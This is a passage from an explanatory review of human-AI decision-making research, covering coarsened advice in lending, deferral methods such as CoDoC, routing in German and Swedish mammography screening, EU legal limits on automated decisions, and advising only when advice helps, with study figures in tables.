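An experiment with professionals found that hiding the exact score, while still giving advice on every case, can help a great deal. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, had about 150 loan specialists in the United States, with an average of 12 years of experience, approve or deny real past loan applications. The specialists earned 10 cents each time they approved a loan that the applicant had repaid on time or denied one that the applicant had not.

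The specialists saw each applicant's age, income, time in their job, credit scores and loan size. After ten practice cases, they decided ten applications in each of five conditions, in random order. One condition had no AI. Another showed the AI's estimate, from 0 to 100, of the chance that the applicant would repay on time. The other three showed only a "yes" or "no" for whether this estimate was above a cutoff of 30, 50 or 70.

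| What the specialist saw | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 67.8% |
| AI's exact score | 69.8% |
| Yes or no at 30% | 68.8% |
| Yes or no at 50% | 73.8% |
| Yes or no at 70% | 66.6% |

The 50% signal beat the exact score by 4 points and no AI by 6. Adjusting for differences between the applications reduced its advantage over the exact score to 2.9 points, which was still statistically significant. The exact score was not significantly better than no AI. Specialists took 42.6 seconds per application with the 50% signal, about 3 seconds (7%) less than with the exact score.

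The cutoff had to be in the right place for the signal to help. With a 70% cutoff, an applicant with a 60% chance of repaying gets a "no" when the better decision is to approve, and with a 30% cutoff, an applicant with a 40% chance gets a "yes" when the better decision is to deny. Neither signal did better than no AI. Approving every application would have been right 66% of the time, about the same as with the 70% signal.

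Dreyfuss and Hoong show that, in theory, the best cutoff for dividing the scores is usually close to the point at which someone who had only the AI's score would switch from "deny" to "approve." That point was 50% here because the bonus was the same for a correct approval and a correct denial. A bank that loses far more on a bad loan than it earns on a good one would need a higher cutoff.

### Why less detail can help

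The specialists gave too much weight to their own reading of the application and too little to the AI. Suppose the AI shows a 55% chance that an applicant will repay, while the specialist estimates 45%. The specialist may deny the loan because 55% seems too weak to change their mind.

With a cutoff at 50%, the specialist sees "yes" instead of 55%. Applicants at 95% also get a "yes", so the signal implies a much higher chance of repayment than 55%, and the specialist may now approve. The applicants at 95% are still approved as long as "yes" is persuasive enough. Pooling makes the weak advice more convincing, and the signal is still true in every case. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that specialists who saw the signal with the 50% cutoff followed it when their own estimate was between about 40% and 90%, and otherwise used their own judgement.

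A designer might try to get the same result by exaggerating the scores, but the benefit may disappear once people learn what the scores mean. Agarwal and colleagues considered a rule for their fact-checkers that would turn every score of 0.75 or above into 1 and every score of 0.32 or below into 0. They predicted accuracy of 74.7% if people took the scores at face value, but 73.3% once people had learned what they meant, slightly below the 73.5% predicted for honest scores. A category avoids this problem because people can know the rule in advance.

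Yes-or-no advice does almost the opposite of withholding. A withholding tool hides a 55% score, while the loan tool turns it into a "yes." Turning it into a "yes" works only if people should follow the AI even when it is unsure.

That was true of the loan experiment. The AI had every detail that the specialists saw, and once its score was known, the specialists' own estimates did not help predict repayment. They would have done best by following the AI on every application, which would have been right 82% of the time. Even with the 50% signal, they were 8 points short of that. The yes-or-no signal is therefore the best of the five designs only if a person must make the decision, as is common in mortgage lending, where lenders remain liable for the loans they approve.

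The fact-checkers, by contrast, could look up information that GPT-4o could not, and they did better than the AI on uncertain statements. A "yes" at 55% would push them towards an answer they could improve on. Agarwal and colleagues' data are consistent with both results. When they changed the goal from accuracy to agreement with the AI, the curve was no longer convex, and the best signal was a two-way split at a probability of about 0.52. A yes-or-no signal makes people agree with the AI more often, which improves decisions only where the AI knows at least as much as they do.

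The experiments also differed in other ways that could matter. The fact-checkers were members of the public, while the specialists were professionals. Stoplight showed people numbers, while the loan tool used the words "yes" and "no." Dreyfuss and Hoong add that the assumption behind V does not suit their setting, because the specialists and the AI had overlapping information. No experiment has compared showing numbers, showing words and withholding advice on the same cases with the same people.

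### Categories between a score and silence

Categories are already common in professional tools. The American mortgage company Fannie Mae provides lenders with software that sorts applications into groups such as "Approve/Eligible," "Refer" and "Ineligible." Some American courts use tools that report a defendant's risk before trial as one of a few levels.

A tool with three categories is similar to one that withholds advice, because both give clear advice on confident cases and treat all uncertain cases alike. But the category tool labels the uncertain cases, so the person knows that the model assessed them and had no firm answer. A tool with two categories gives a "yes" or "no" even on uncertain cases, which is useful if the AI is better than the person on them. In the 1,000-case example the AI is worse on those cases, so a person who always followed its "yes" or "no" would lose 20 right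 answers out of 400.

However, categories do not make people ignore bad advice, as the nine confidence bands on the knee scans showed. People also do not always choose the format that helps them most. When Dreyfuss and Hoong let the specialists pick, 69 chose the exact score, 45 a yes-or-no signal and 35 no AI. Half of those who had performed best with a yes-or-no signal chose the exact score. Many also set their preferred cutoff above 50%, perhaps because lenders train them to pick out clearly good applicants.

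The best category may also vary from person to person. Dreyfuss and Hoong used a statistical model of each specialist's past decisions to estimate that 55% of them should keep the 50% cutoff, while 30% would do better with a 70% cutoff and 15% with a 30% cutoff. In the model, matching people to cutoffs this way added a further 2.5 points, but the researchers had not yet tested it. Agarwal and colleagues found little benefit from tailoring, even though their more careful participants were noticeably more accurate.

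The main difficulty with a simple signal is that the person may know things the model doesn't. Guo and Spiess (2026) give the example of a manager who chooses among job applicants after an algorithm has screened their résumés. A recommendation to hire or reject may not be enough for the manager to combine the algorithm's result with their own knowledge and preferences, so Guo and Spiess propose highlighting the features that matter most in each case. In *Paternalistic Information Design*, Braghieri (2026) concludes that for medical reports and AI-assisted lending, less detailed information leads to better decisions under some conditions, but under others it necessarily leaves people worse off than the best achievable outcome.

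## The case for dividing cases between the AI and people

In the fact-checking experiment, the most accurate policies used a form of routing, in which the AI decided the statements it was confident about and people decided the rest. Advocates of routing agree that a person should decide alone when the AI is unsure. They argue that giving people the last word does harm when the AI is nearly always right, because people will sometimes overrule it.

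In the 1,000-case example, routing gives 820 right answers. Under withholding, a person who overrules one in ten of the AI's 570 right answers on the confident cases loses 57 of them. Even if that person also corrected all 30 of the AI's mistakes on those cases, the total would be 793, fewer than the 800 the AI gets right by itself.

Routing also saves labour. In German breast screening, two radiologists independently read every woman's X-rays, and the programme finds cancer in about six women per 1,000.

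A good division of cases depends on the person's accuracy as well as the AI's. If the AI has a 70% chance of being right on a case, it should decide that case when the person has a 60% chance, but leave it to the person when they have an 80% chance. A threshold on the AI's confidence score doesn't take into account the person's chance of being right.

### Training a model to answer or defer

Researchers call the method of learning this comparison from data "learning to defer". David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel introduced it in 2018, and Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag gave it a firmer mathematical basis in 2020. Older work on models that may decline to answer, which goes back to Chow's rule, does not account for the human expert's accuracy, as Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) point out in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven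 deferral*.

For each past case, the training data contain the material to judge (such as an image), the right answer, and the answer a person gave. The model can choose one of the possible answers or defer to a person. It is penalized if it answers incorrectly, or if it defers on a case where the person's recorded answer was wrong. Training reduces the total penalty, so the model learns to defer on the kinds of cases that people handle better than it does. A developer can also add a small penalty for every deferral to account for the time the person spends.

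Simply counting mistakes does not work as a training signal, because a tiny change to the model usually leaves the count the same and so gives no hint of which way to adjust it. Mozannar and Sontag replaced the count with a smooth penalty for each case:

−log p(right answer) − [1 if the person was right, otherwise 0] × log p(defer)

Here p is the share of the model's total score that it gives an option, and the shares of all the answers and "defer" add up to 1. The first term rewards the model for favouring the right answer, and the second rewards it for favouring "defer" on cases that the person got right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, each answer's share becomes proportional to the probability that the answer is right, and the share for "defer" to the probability that the person is right. Choosing the option with the largest share then sends a case to the person when they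 are more likely to be right than the model's best answer.

Training a model to decide cases and to choose which ones to leave to people at the same time can also produce a better model for the team. Suppose a lender receives 500 applications from salaried people and 500 from self-employed people. Loan officers decide 70% of the first group correctly and 90% of the second. A simple model trained to answer everything gets 80% of each group right, so the best division gives the model the salaried applicants and the officers the self-employed, for 850 correct decisions. A model that learns during training that officers will take the self-employed can specialise in salaried applicants. If this raises its accuracy on them to 88%, the team makes 890 correct decisions.

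To get this gain, the developer must be able to retrain the model and have people's answers to the training cases. The model also learns the strengths of the people who supplied those answers, and it may later work with different people.

### A deferral rule for a model that nobody can retrain

Hospitals that buy a diagnostic system can rarely meet those conditions. Regulators often require the system to stay in a fixed form, and makers may not share its inner workings. Dvijotham and colleagues, most of them at Google and DeepMind, therefore built a small separate program called CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) that can work with any such system. In *Nature Medicine* they published the final version in July 2023. On the same day, Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, listed the three things it needs for each past case:

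- the AI's score, from 0 (certain that there is no disease) to 1 (certain that there is)
- the clinician's reading of the image
- whether the disease was present, as a biopsy or later follow-up showed

CoDoC never uses the image itself, and a few hundred cases are typically enough to train it.

The rule balances sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, against specificity, the share of people without it whom the system clears. An operator chooses the score above which the AI's answer counts as "disease" and a weight λ between 0 and 1. CoDoC then searches for the division of cases that maximises λ × sensitivity + (1 − λ) × specificity.

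CoDoC decides whether to defer to clinicians separately for each AI score. If the AI's answer would be "no disease", deferring catches the diseased patients whom clinicians flag, but adds false positives for the healthy patients they flag by mistake. If the AI's answer would be "disease", deferring avoids false positives for the healthy patients whom clinicians clear, but misses the diseased patients they clear by mistake. CoDoC defers when the weighted gain is larger than the weighted loss.

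For example, suppose the past cases include 100 people with a disease and 10,000 without it. In one narrow band of scores, the AI would clear 5 people who have the disease and 1,000 who do not. Clinicians flagged 3 of the 5 and 80 of the 1,000, so deferring this band to them would raise sensitivity by 3 percentage points and lower specificity by 0.8. With λ at 0.5, the weighted gain in sensitivity (1.5) is larger than the weighted loss in specificity (0.4), so clinicians should read these cases. An operator more worried about false positives might set λ at 0.2. The loss is then slightly larger than the gain (0.64 against 0.6), so the AI's answer is used.

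In practice the AI usually handles cases with very low or very high scores, and clinicians handle those in a middle range. Screening data contain few people with the disease, so counts within a narrow band of scores vary a lot by chance. CoDoC smooths the counts by letting each case count a little towards neighbouring scores. On large datasets, smoothing gave almost the same results as searching for the best pair of thresholds. Smoothing did better on a small American dataset, where only 26 cancers were available for tuning.

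### CoDoC on breast cancer and tuberculosis

The main test used mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. In the UK, two readers look at each mammogram. The second can see the first's opinion, and a third may settle disagreements. Dvijotham and colleagues call this procedure the gold standard of care.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
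|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Two readers, with a third if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, deferring to the two readers, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC, deferring to the two readers, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |

The AI alone does worse than the two readers on both measures, but dividing the cases between the AI and the readers works better than using either alone. This is possible only because they tend to misjudge different women.

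Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives than double reading at the same false-negative rate, and 66% less work for clinicians, who would make 0.7 readings per woman instead of 2.1. The figures in the table show a somewhat smaller drop in false positives, from 3.9% of healthy women to 3.1%, or about a fifth. Recalls for further tests, which include women with cancer, would fall from 48 to 41 per 1,000.

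CoDoC also sent more women over 70 to the readers, although it had no information about age. The AI was much less specific than the reader in this group, and its scores reflected that weakness enough for the deferral rule to detect it. Deferral recovered much of the lost accuracy for these women but did not make the team better than the reader.

In the tuberculosis test, the decision was whom to send for a laboratory sputum test on the basis of a chest X-ray. The test used records of 23,954 people from screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh, half for training CoDoC and half for testing it. Radiologists and five commercial AI systems had each read the X-rays. For three of the systems, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% compared with the AI alone, at about the same sensitivity. The largest improvement raised specificity from 62.7% to 67.7% and needed a radiologist for about one person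 in four.

CoDoC did not significantly improve the other two systems, which were the most accurate. To test whether a better rule could, the researchers let CoDoC defer on as many as ten separate ranges of scores and tuned it on the test cases themselves, which gives any rule an unfair advantage. The result was still barely better than the AI alone. The radiologists were less accurate than these two systems, and no range of scores could isolate enough cases on which the radiologists did better. A hospital with its own past readings could run the same check before buying a routing system.

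A routing rule can also go out of date. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial installation of Google's mammography AI at 12 sites, where it processed 9,266 cases without affecting anyone's care. The distribution of the data had shifted from that of earlier mammograms, and the threshold needed recalibrating. In a routing system, an uncorrected shift like this changes which women's mammograms are never read by a doctor.

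### Acting on the confident mammograms

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) tested a division similar to CoDoC's on German screening data in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*. The team included staff of the Berlin company Vara. They set two thresholds on the AI's score. The system classified examinations below the lower threshold as normal and triggered a "safety net", a warning of possible cancer, for those above the upper one. For examinations between the two, the system withheld its classification and radiologists decided without it.

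The team chose the thresholds using one set of past examinations and tested them on others, including 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two screening sites that had supplied no training data.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Examinations correctly cleared by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | None |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| AI and radiologist, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
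| AI and radiologist, set to clear more | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| AI and radiologist, set to clear fewer and warn more | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

As in the English data, the AI improved the team even though it was less accurate than the radiologists overall, because it outperformed them on the examinations where it was confident. The last two rows show that the labour saved depends on the operator's goal. Having the AI clear almost three-quarters of examinations roughly preserved a single radiologist's sensitivity, while the setting that found the most cancers left more than half the work to people.

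Leibig and colleagues calculated these results from readings that radiologists had made years earlier without AI, and CoDoC's results also came from past readings. The Leibig calculation counts every confident AI classification as final, including the wrong ones. It also defines sensitivity as a share of the cancers that the screening programme had found, so it leaves out cancers that both original readers missed, whether or not the AI detected them.

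### What radiologists saw in German screening centres

A later version of Vara's software went into routine use at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists in the PRAIM study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The software used two thresholds, as in the simulation, but it did not decide any cases.

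| AI's score | What a radiologist using the AI viewer saw | Share of examinations |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | A "normal" tag in the list of examinations, before reading | 56.7% |
| In between | No tag and no warning | About 42% |
| Very high | Nothing at first, then a warning with the suspicious area marked if the radiologist had judged the examination normal | 1.5% |

PRAIM is evidence about withholding more than about routing, because radiologists received confident advice, got none on uncertain examinations, and made every decision themselves. A radiologist who saw no "normal" tag still knew that the AI had not classed the examination as clearly normal. Among women in the AI group, radiologists found cancer in 0.13 per 1,000 examinations with the tag and 15.7 per 1,000 without it.

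By design, the radiologist saw the safety net's warning only after reading the examination unaided and calling it normal, which limits the influence of a wrong suggestion. The simulation had assumed that radiologists would accept every warning, but in PRAIM they accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 they saw, or 48%. The accepted warnings led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of the cancers found in the AI group. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected warnings were right.

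### Correcting for the radiologists' choices

Eisemann and colleagues compared examinations that at least one radiologist had read in the AI viewer with examinations that both radiologists had read in ordinary software. Radiologists could see the "normal" tags when they chose the viewer for each examination. Some read all the tagged examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a feature for enlarging all four images together. As a result, 59.4% of examinations in the AI group were tagged "normal", compared with 53.3% in the control group.

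Because of this behaviour, the researchers could not use their original plan of analysis. They instead estimated, for each examination, the probability that the pair of radiologists would use the AI viewer, given who they were and whether the examination had the tag. Examinations that the pair was about equally likely to read with or without AI received the most weight, and those that the pair almost always or almost never read with AI received little.

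| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before correction | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after correction | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, before correction | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after correction | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After correction, the AI group had 17.6% more cancers found (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls were 2.5% lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Before correction, recalls were clearly higher in the AI group, so the claim that AI found more cancers without more recalls depends on this correction. A placebo test of the method, where the true effect should be zero, gave a difference of 0.8%, but its interval of −9.9% to 11.6% does not rule out a sizeable bias.

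More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become invasive. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the gain may therefore be overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have harmed the woman. Eisemann and colleagues expect two to three years of follow-up to show whether fewer women develop cancer between screenings.

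They also calculated what would have happened if the AI had closed every examination tagged "normal" without a person reading it. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, while recalls would have been 15% lower and readings 56.7% lower. Radiologists in the AI group had recalled 1,905 women whose examinations were tagged "normal", and 20 of these women had cancer. Closing these examinations automatically would have avoided about 95 recalls for each cancer missed, whereas the AI group as a whole had about seven recalls for each cancer found.

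The true number of missed cancers could be higher than 20. In the control group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations tagged as normal, or 0.23 per 1,000, nearly twice the rate in the AI group. The numbers are small, and radiologists may have switched software when a tagged examination looked odd. But one would also expect this difference if people look less closely at an examination that the software has already called normal.

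### Evidence since PRAIM

PRAIM's lead investigator, Alexander Katalinic, told Inside Precision Medicine that AI could probably replace at least one of the two readers, though perhaps only on mammograms tagged as normal. According to *Erkennt KI Brustkrebs besser als zwei Radiologen?*, an article in the German web magazine Dr. Web, Vara's software received European certification as an independent second reader in October 2025.

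The strongest new evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI and so avoids PRAIM's selection problem. The AI determined how many people read each examination, and about 90% went to a single radiologist supported by AI, according to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Standard screening uses two readers for every examination. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44% reduction in reading work.

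MASAI's final results, published in January 2026, include interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The difference could be due to chance, but the results rule out a large increase in interval cancers with AI. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The trial supports spending less human time on examinations that an AI rates as low-risk, but a radiologist still read every one, so it did not test leaving any examination to the AI alone.

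### What is left for people when the AI takes the easy cases

Routing changes the work people do. Past readings cannot show how they would respond to that change, because the radiologists in the CoDoC and Leibig data were reading the usual mix of examinations.

The cases left to people take longer to read. In PRAIM, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on an examination tagged "normal" and 67 seconds on any other. If the AI had decided the tagged ones alone, radiologists in the AI group would have had 59% fewer examinations but saved only 46% of their reading time. They would also have lost the quick cases that break up the difficult ones. Neither PRAIM nor the simulations measured whether people tire or make more mistakes when every case is difficult.

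The share of positives among the cases left to people can change too. It rises when a tool removes only the easy negatives. Without the tagged examinations, cancers would have made up 15.7 per 1,000 of the examinations left to PRAIM's radiologists, about two and a half times the 6.4 per 1,000 in the AI group as a whole. Leibig and colleagues report that the share of cancers among their referred examinations was similar to that in the whole population, because their AI removed confident positives as well as confident negatives.

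When more of the women whose scans a radiologist reads have cancer, a suspicious finding is more likely to be cancer. Suppose a radiologist flags 87.2% of cancers and 6.6% of healthy women, as in Leibig and colleagues' data. If 6.4 in 1,000 women have cancer, about 8% of the women flagged have it. If 15.7 in 1,000 do, the share rises to about 17%. Radiologists who do not adjust may dismiss findings that now deserve a recall, though seeing cancers more often may make radiologists more alert.

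People could also lose practice. A radiologist who rarely sees an ordinary mammogram has fewer chances to learn how much healthy breasts vary, and new radiologists might never learn it well. The routing rule would then use an outdated estimate of human accuracy and keep sending people cases they no longer handle better than the AI. This objection is plausible, but none of these studies lasted long enough, or removed enough cases, to test it.

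Sending people a random tenth of the cases that the AI could close would leave them some easy work. In PRAIM, it would have reduced the share of examinations the AI closed from 57% to 51%. But it would be a poor way to monitor the AI. At the rate in PRAIM's AI group, radiologists would find only two cancers in a tenth of the tagged examinations, about 15,500. A screening programme would learn more about the AI's mistakes by tracking interval cancers.

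### Where the law requires a person

Cases can be routed to the AI alone only where the law lets software make the decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, as the refusal of a loan can. It makes exceptions for explicit consent, for contracts that need such a decision and for decisions authorised by law, with stricter conditions for health data. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee and override them and stay aware of the risk of relying on them too much. It does not require a person to decide every case, but a system that closes most cases without human review would need some other effective form of oversight. After amendments reported in the *National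 Law Review* article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the Act's high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Having someone approve every AI answer may not satisfy the purpose of such rules. *Beyond Automation* (Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that meaningful oversight in medicine takes competence and independent judgement as well as a person's presence. Where a person must make the decision, designers can still choose between withholding uncertain advice and showing all of it.

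## The case for advising only when it will help the person deciding

Some researchers think advice is worth showing when the person would otherwise get the case wrong and would accept the correction. They consider the AI's confidence the wrong test, whether designers use it to withhold uncertain advice or show it as a score beside all advice.

Suppose a loan officer is about to reject two applicants. For the first, the AI is 95% confident that rejection is right, so its advice would change nothing. For the second, the AI is 65% confident that the officer should approve, and the applicant would in fact repay, so its advice could prevent a mistake. A tool that shows advice only when the AI is at least 90% confident would show the first recommendation and withhold the second.

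In the 1,000-case example, a person working alone gets 150 of the 400 cases where the AI is unsure wrong. If the AI's mistakes are independent of the person's, the AI is right on about 86 of those 150. It is also wrong on about 106 of the 250 cases that the person gets right. A confidence threshold hides the AI's advice in all 400 cases, while an ideal rule would show it in the 86 and hide it in the 106. It is difficult to tell these two groups apart before anyone knows the right answer.

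### Asking the person first

American judges often see a computed risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, used this task to test a tool that waits for the person's answer before deciding whether to advise. They had found a problem with always giving advice in data from an earlier experiment, where people made a prediction, saw the algorithm's, and could then revise their own. In 36% of cases the person's first prediction was more accurate than the algorithm's, and in about a third of those cases seeing the algorithm's prediction made the person's worse.

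In the new experiment, 1,096 online workers each read descriptions of 50 real defendants. They estimated, in steps of 10%, how likely each defendant was to commit another crime before trial or fail to appear in court. The tool then either showed the AI's estimate and let the person revise their own, or showed nothing and kept the person's first estimate.

Noti and Chen used two models. The first, trained on 47,141 past defendants, estimated each defendant's risk, and the second, the advising policy, decided whether to show that estimate. They trained the policy on 6,250 predictions that 250 other people had made without help. They labelled a prediction "advise" if the AI's estimate was closer than the person's to what the defendant went on to do, which was true of a third of the predictions. The policy's inputs were the description of the defendant, the AI's estimate and the person's own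 estimate.

The experiment compared five conditions. The third column of the table shows how often each policy was correct, meaning that it showed the AI's estimate when that estimate was more accurate than the person's first one and hid it otherwise.

| Condition | When the AI's estimate appeared | Right choice | Quadratic score | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Advice | Never | 52.5% | 0.719 | 0.560 |
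| Random | On randomly chosen cases | 58.4% | 0.755 | 0.578 |
| Update | Always, after the first estimate | 42.0% | 0.770 | 0.578 |
| Learned | When the trained policy chose to show it | 74.1% | 0.781 | 0.622 |
| Omniscient | Only when it was more accurate than the person's | 100% | 0.825 | 0.653 |

The quadratic score is 1 minus the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 if the defendant kept them. The linear score is 1 minus the absolute difference. Someone who predicts 30% for a defendant who keeps the terms gets a linear score of 0.7 and a quadratic score of 0.91.

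People did better on both scores with the trained policy than with constant advice, and the differences were statistically significant. Advising less often did not help by itself, since the Random condition was no better than constant advice on either score. The Omniscient condition relied on knowing what each defendant later did, so it is an upper limit that no real policy can reach.

Noti and Chen conclude that people advised under the trained policy performed about as well as the AI alone, but this depends on the score. People did better than the AI on the linear score (0.622 against about 0.60) and worse on the quadratic one (0.781 against 0.801). The quadratic score is the better guide because honest answers score highest on average, while the linear score rewards extreme guesses. For a defendant with a true risk of 30%, an answer of 0% has an average linear score of 0.70, and an answer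 of 30% has 0.58. On the quadratic score, the trained policy's advantage over constant advice is only 0.011.

The mix of errors also changed. If an estimate above 30% counts as "high risk", people with the trained policy wrongly rated 22.9% of the defendants who kept the terms as high risk, compared with 38.0% under constant advice. But they missed 51.4% of those who broke the terms, compared with 41.8%. A court more worried about missed violations than about needless detention could reasonably prefer constant advice.

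### Stronger responses and some learning

People followed advice more often when they got less of it. When the AI's estimate differed from their own, participants switched to the AI's exact estimate 73.5% of the time under the trained policy and 30.5% of the time under constant advice. The rate was 68.3% even when the advice came at random, so good timing explains little of the gap. Among participants who received advice at random, those who happened to get less of it followed it more often. Noti and Chen call this the scarcity effect and suggest that people get used to constant advice and stop attending to it. They add that their experiment cannot separate scarcity from other differences between the conditions.

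Participants also seemed to learn from the advice. With the trained policy, 62.5% of their first estimates were at least as accurate as the AI's, compared with 58.0% under constant advice and 52.5% with no advice. This share grew over the 50 cases only in the Learned and Omniscient conditions, and as people improved, the policy advised them less. However, they improved mostly relative to the AI, and their first estimates came only slightly closer to what the defendants actually did.

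Constant advice also made people imitate the AI. The AI never gave a risk of 0%, and people who always saw its estimates almost stopped giving that answer too. People without advice gave it in 10.5% of cases, and they were more accurate than usual when they did. With the trained policy, people still gave it in 11.0% of cases and kept that accuracy.

All of this evidence comes from online workers who had no legal training and no defendant in front of them. Judges know more than the descriptions contain, and they might respond differently to an estimate that appears only when a program has judged their own estimate to be poor.

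### Predicting whether the person will accept advice

Noti and Chen's policy predicts whether the AI's estimate is better than the person's, but not whether the person will accept it. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2022) adds the second prediction in a method called TeamRules. For each person, it produces a tailored set of short "if … then" rules, such as a rule for denying a loan to applicants with a certain credit history.

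To build the rules, the developer first records the person's decisions on past cases, how confident they were in each, and whether they gave way when an AI disagreed. A model then estimates the chance that the person will accept contrary advice on a given case. Earlier research had found that people who are sure of their own answer are less likely to accept it. Training then searches for the rules with the smallest total penalty, where the penalty for each case is:

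P(the person accepts) × [1 if the answer is wrong, otherwise 0] + α × [1 if the answer contradicts the person, otherwise 0]

The "answer" is the AI's recommendation if a rule covers the case, and the person's own answer if none does. The first term favors rules for cases where the person will listen, because a correction has no value if the person rejects it. The second term penalizes disagreements because they take time and effort to deal with. If α is 0.3, ten disagreements count as much as three wrong decisions. If α is 1, a disagreement counts as much as the mistake it might correct, so the best policy is to give no advice. In use, the tool also shows no advice if the estimated chance of acceptance is below 50%.

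Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang tested TeamRules on three real and two artificial datasets, using simulated people. One kind accepted advice only on cases where they were weak, another did so most of the time, and a third accepted advice only where they were already right. The table shows the share of wrong final decisions in the loan dataset when disagreements carried no penalty.

| Simulated person | Alone | Rules that advise on every case | TeamRules |
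|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts advice where they are weak | 22.9% | 10.0% | 11.1% |
| Usually accepts advice where they are weak | 22.9% | 24.1% | 21.1% |
| Accepts advice only where they are already right | 22.0% | 41.2% | 22.0% |

Constant advice is slightly better for someone who judges advice perfectly, as decision theory predicts, but it nearly doubles the errors of someone who judges it badly. TeamRules prevents those extra errors by giving that person no advice. The middle row is probably closest to real experts, and it shows a gain of 1.8 points over working alone. The gain was between 0.1 and 0.9 points in the other four datasets. Most of the method's value therefore comes from avoiding harm.

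A comparison method that learned from the person's past decisions but ignored acceptance had an error rate of 21.5% in the middle row, so modelling acceptance reduced errors by 0.4 points there. This benefit grew as the penalty for disagreements increased. These results assume that the tool knows exactly which advice the person will accept. In another test, with α at 0.3, TeamRules generally still beat the comparison method when its predictions of acceptance were only 60% to 85% accurate, depending on the setting. Nobody in the study used the tool, so these figures describe how the method performs if people behave as the simulation assumes.

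### Advice after a disagreement, or on request

A simpler way to give advice only where it can help is to ask for the person's answer first and show the AI's only if the two differ. The "safety net" in the German breast-screening software worked in much the same way.

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a task like checking a passport, in which people decide whether two photographs show the same man. The AI was right on 92.5% of the pairs. Participants answered "match" or "mismatch" and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs, after which they could change their answer.

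Converted to 1,000 pairs, the results of this experiment, with 86 participants, look like this:

| | Pairs | What the person saw | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, person agreed | 827 | Nothing | 827 | 0 |
| AI right, person disagreed | 98 | The AI's answer | 58 | 40 |
| AI wrong, person disagreed | 56 | The AI's answer | 47 | 9 |
| AI wrong, person agreed | 19 | Nothing | 0 | 19 |

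People would have been right on about 883 pairs if they had kept their first answers, and they were right on 932 after seeing the advice. They were better at rejecting wrong advice than at accepting right advice, since they rejected 84% of the wrong advice but also 41% of the right advice. They also felt more confident when they rejected wrong advice than when they accepted right advice.

People followed wrong advice on 2.1% of all pairs when the AI's answer appeared on every pair from the start, and on 0.9% when it appeared only after a disagreement. Total accuracy was about 92.3% with constant advice and 93.2% with advice on disagreement, a difference that could be due to chance. Both accuracies were significantly higher than with no advice.

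In another experiment, with 80 people, the AI's answer appeared only if they pressed a key. They asked for it on 26.5% of pairs. They followed the advice more often when they had asked for it, whether it was right or wrong, probably because they asked when they had no firm view. Compared with seeing the AI's answer from the start, people did worse on pairs where the AI was right, because they often didn't ask for its answer, and somewhat better on pairs where it was wrong. Overall accuracy was about the same.

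In a third experiment, people saw the AI's answer on every pair but saw its similarity rating, a percentage, only if they asked. They asked for the rating on 12.6% of pairs, then followed the AI less and made more mistakes. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance while increasing under-reliance. They suggest it for settings such as passport control, where some scepticism is useful. However, the participants were not passport officers, and the AI made too few mistakes for the researchers to measure over-reliance precisely.

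### Hidden suggestions in code editors

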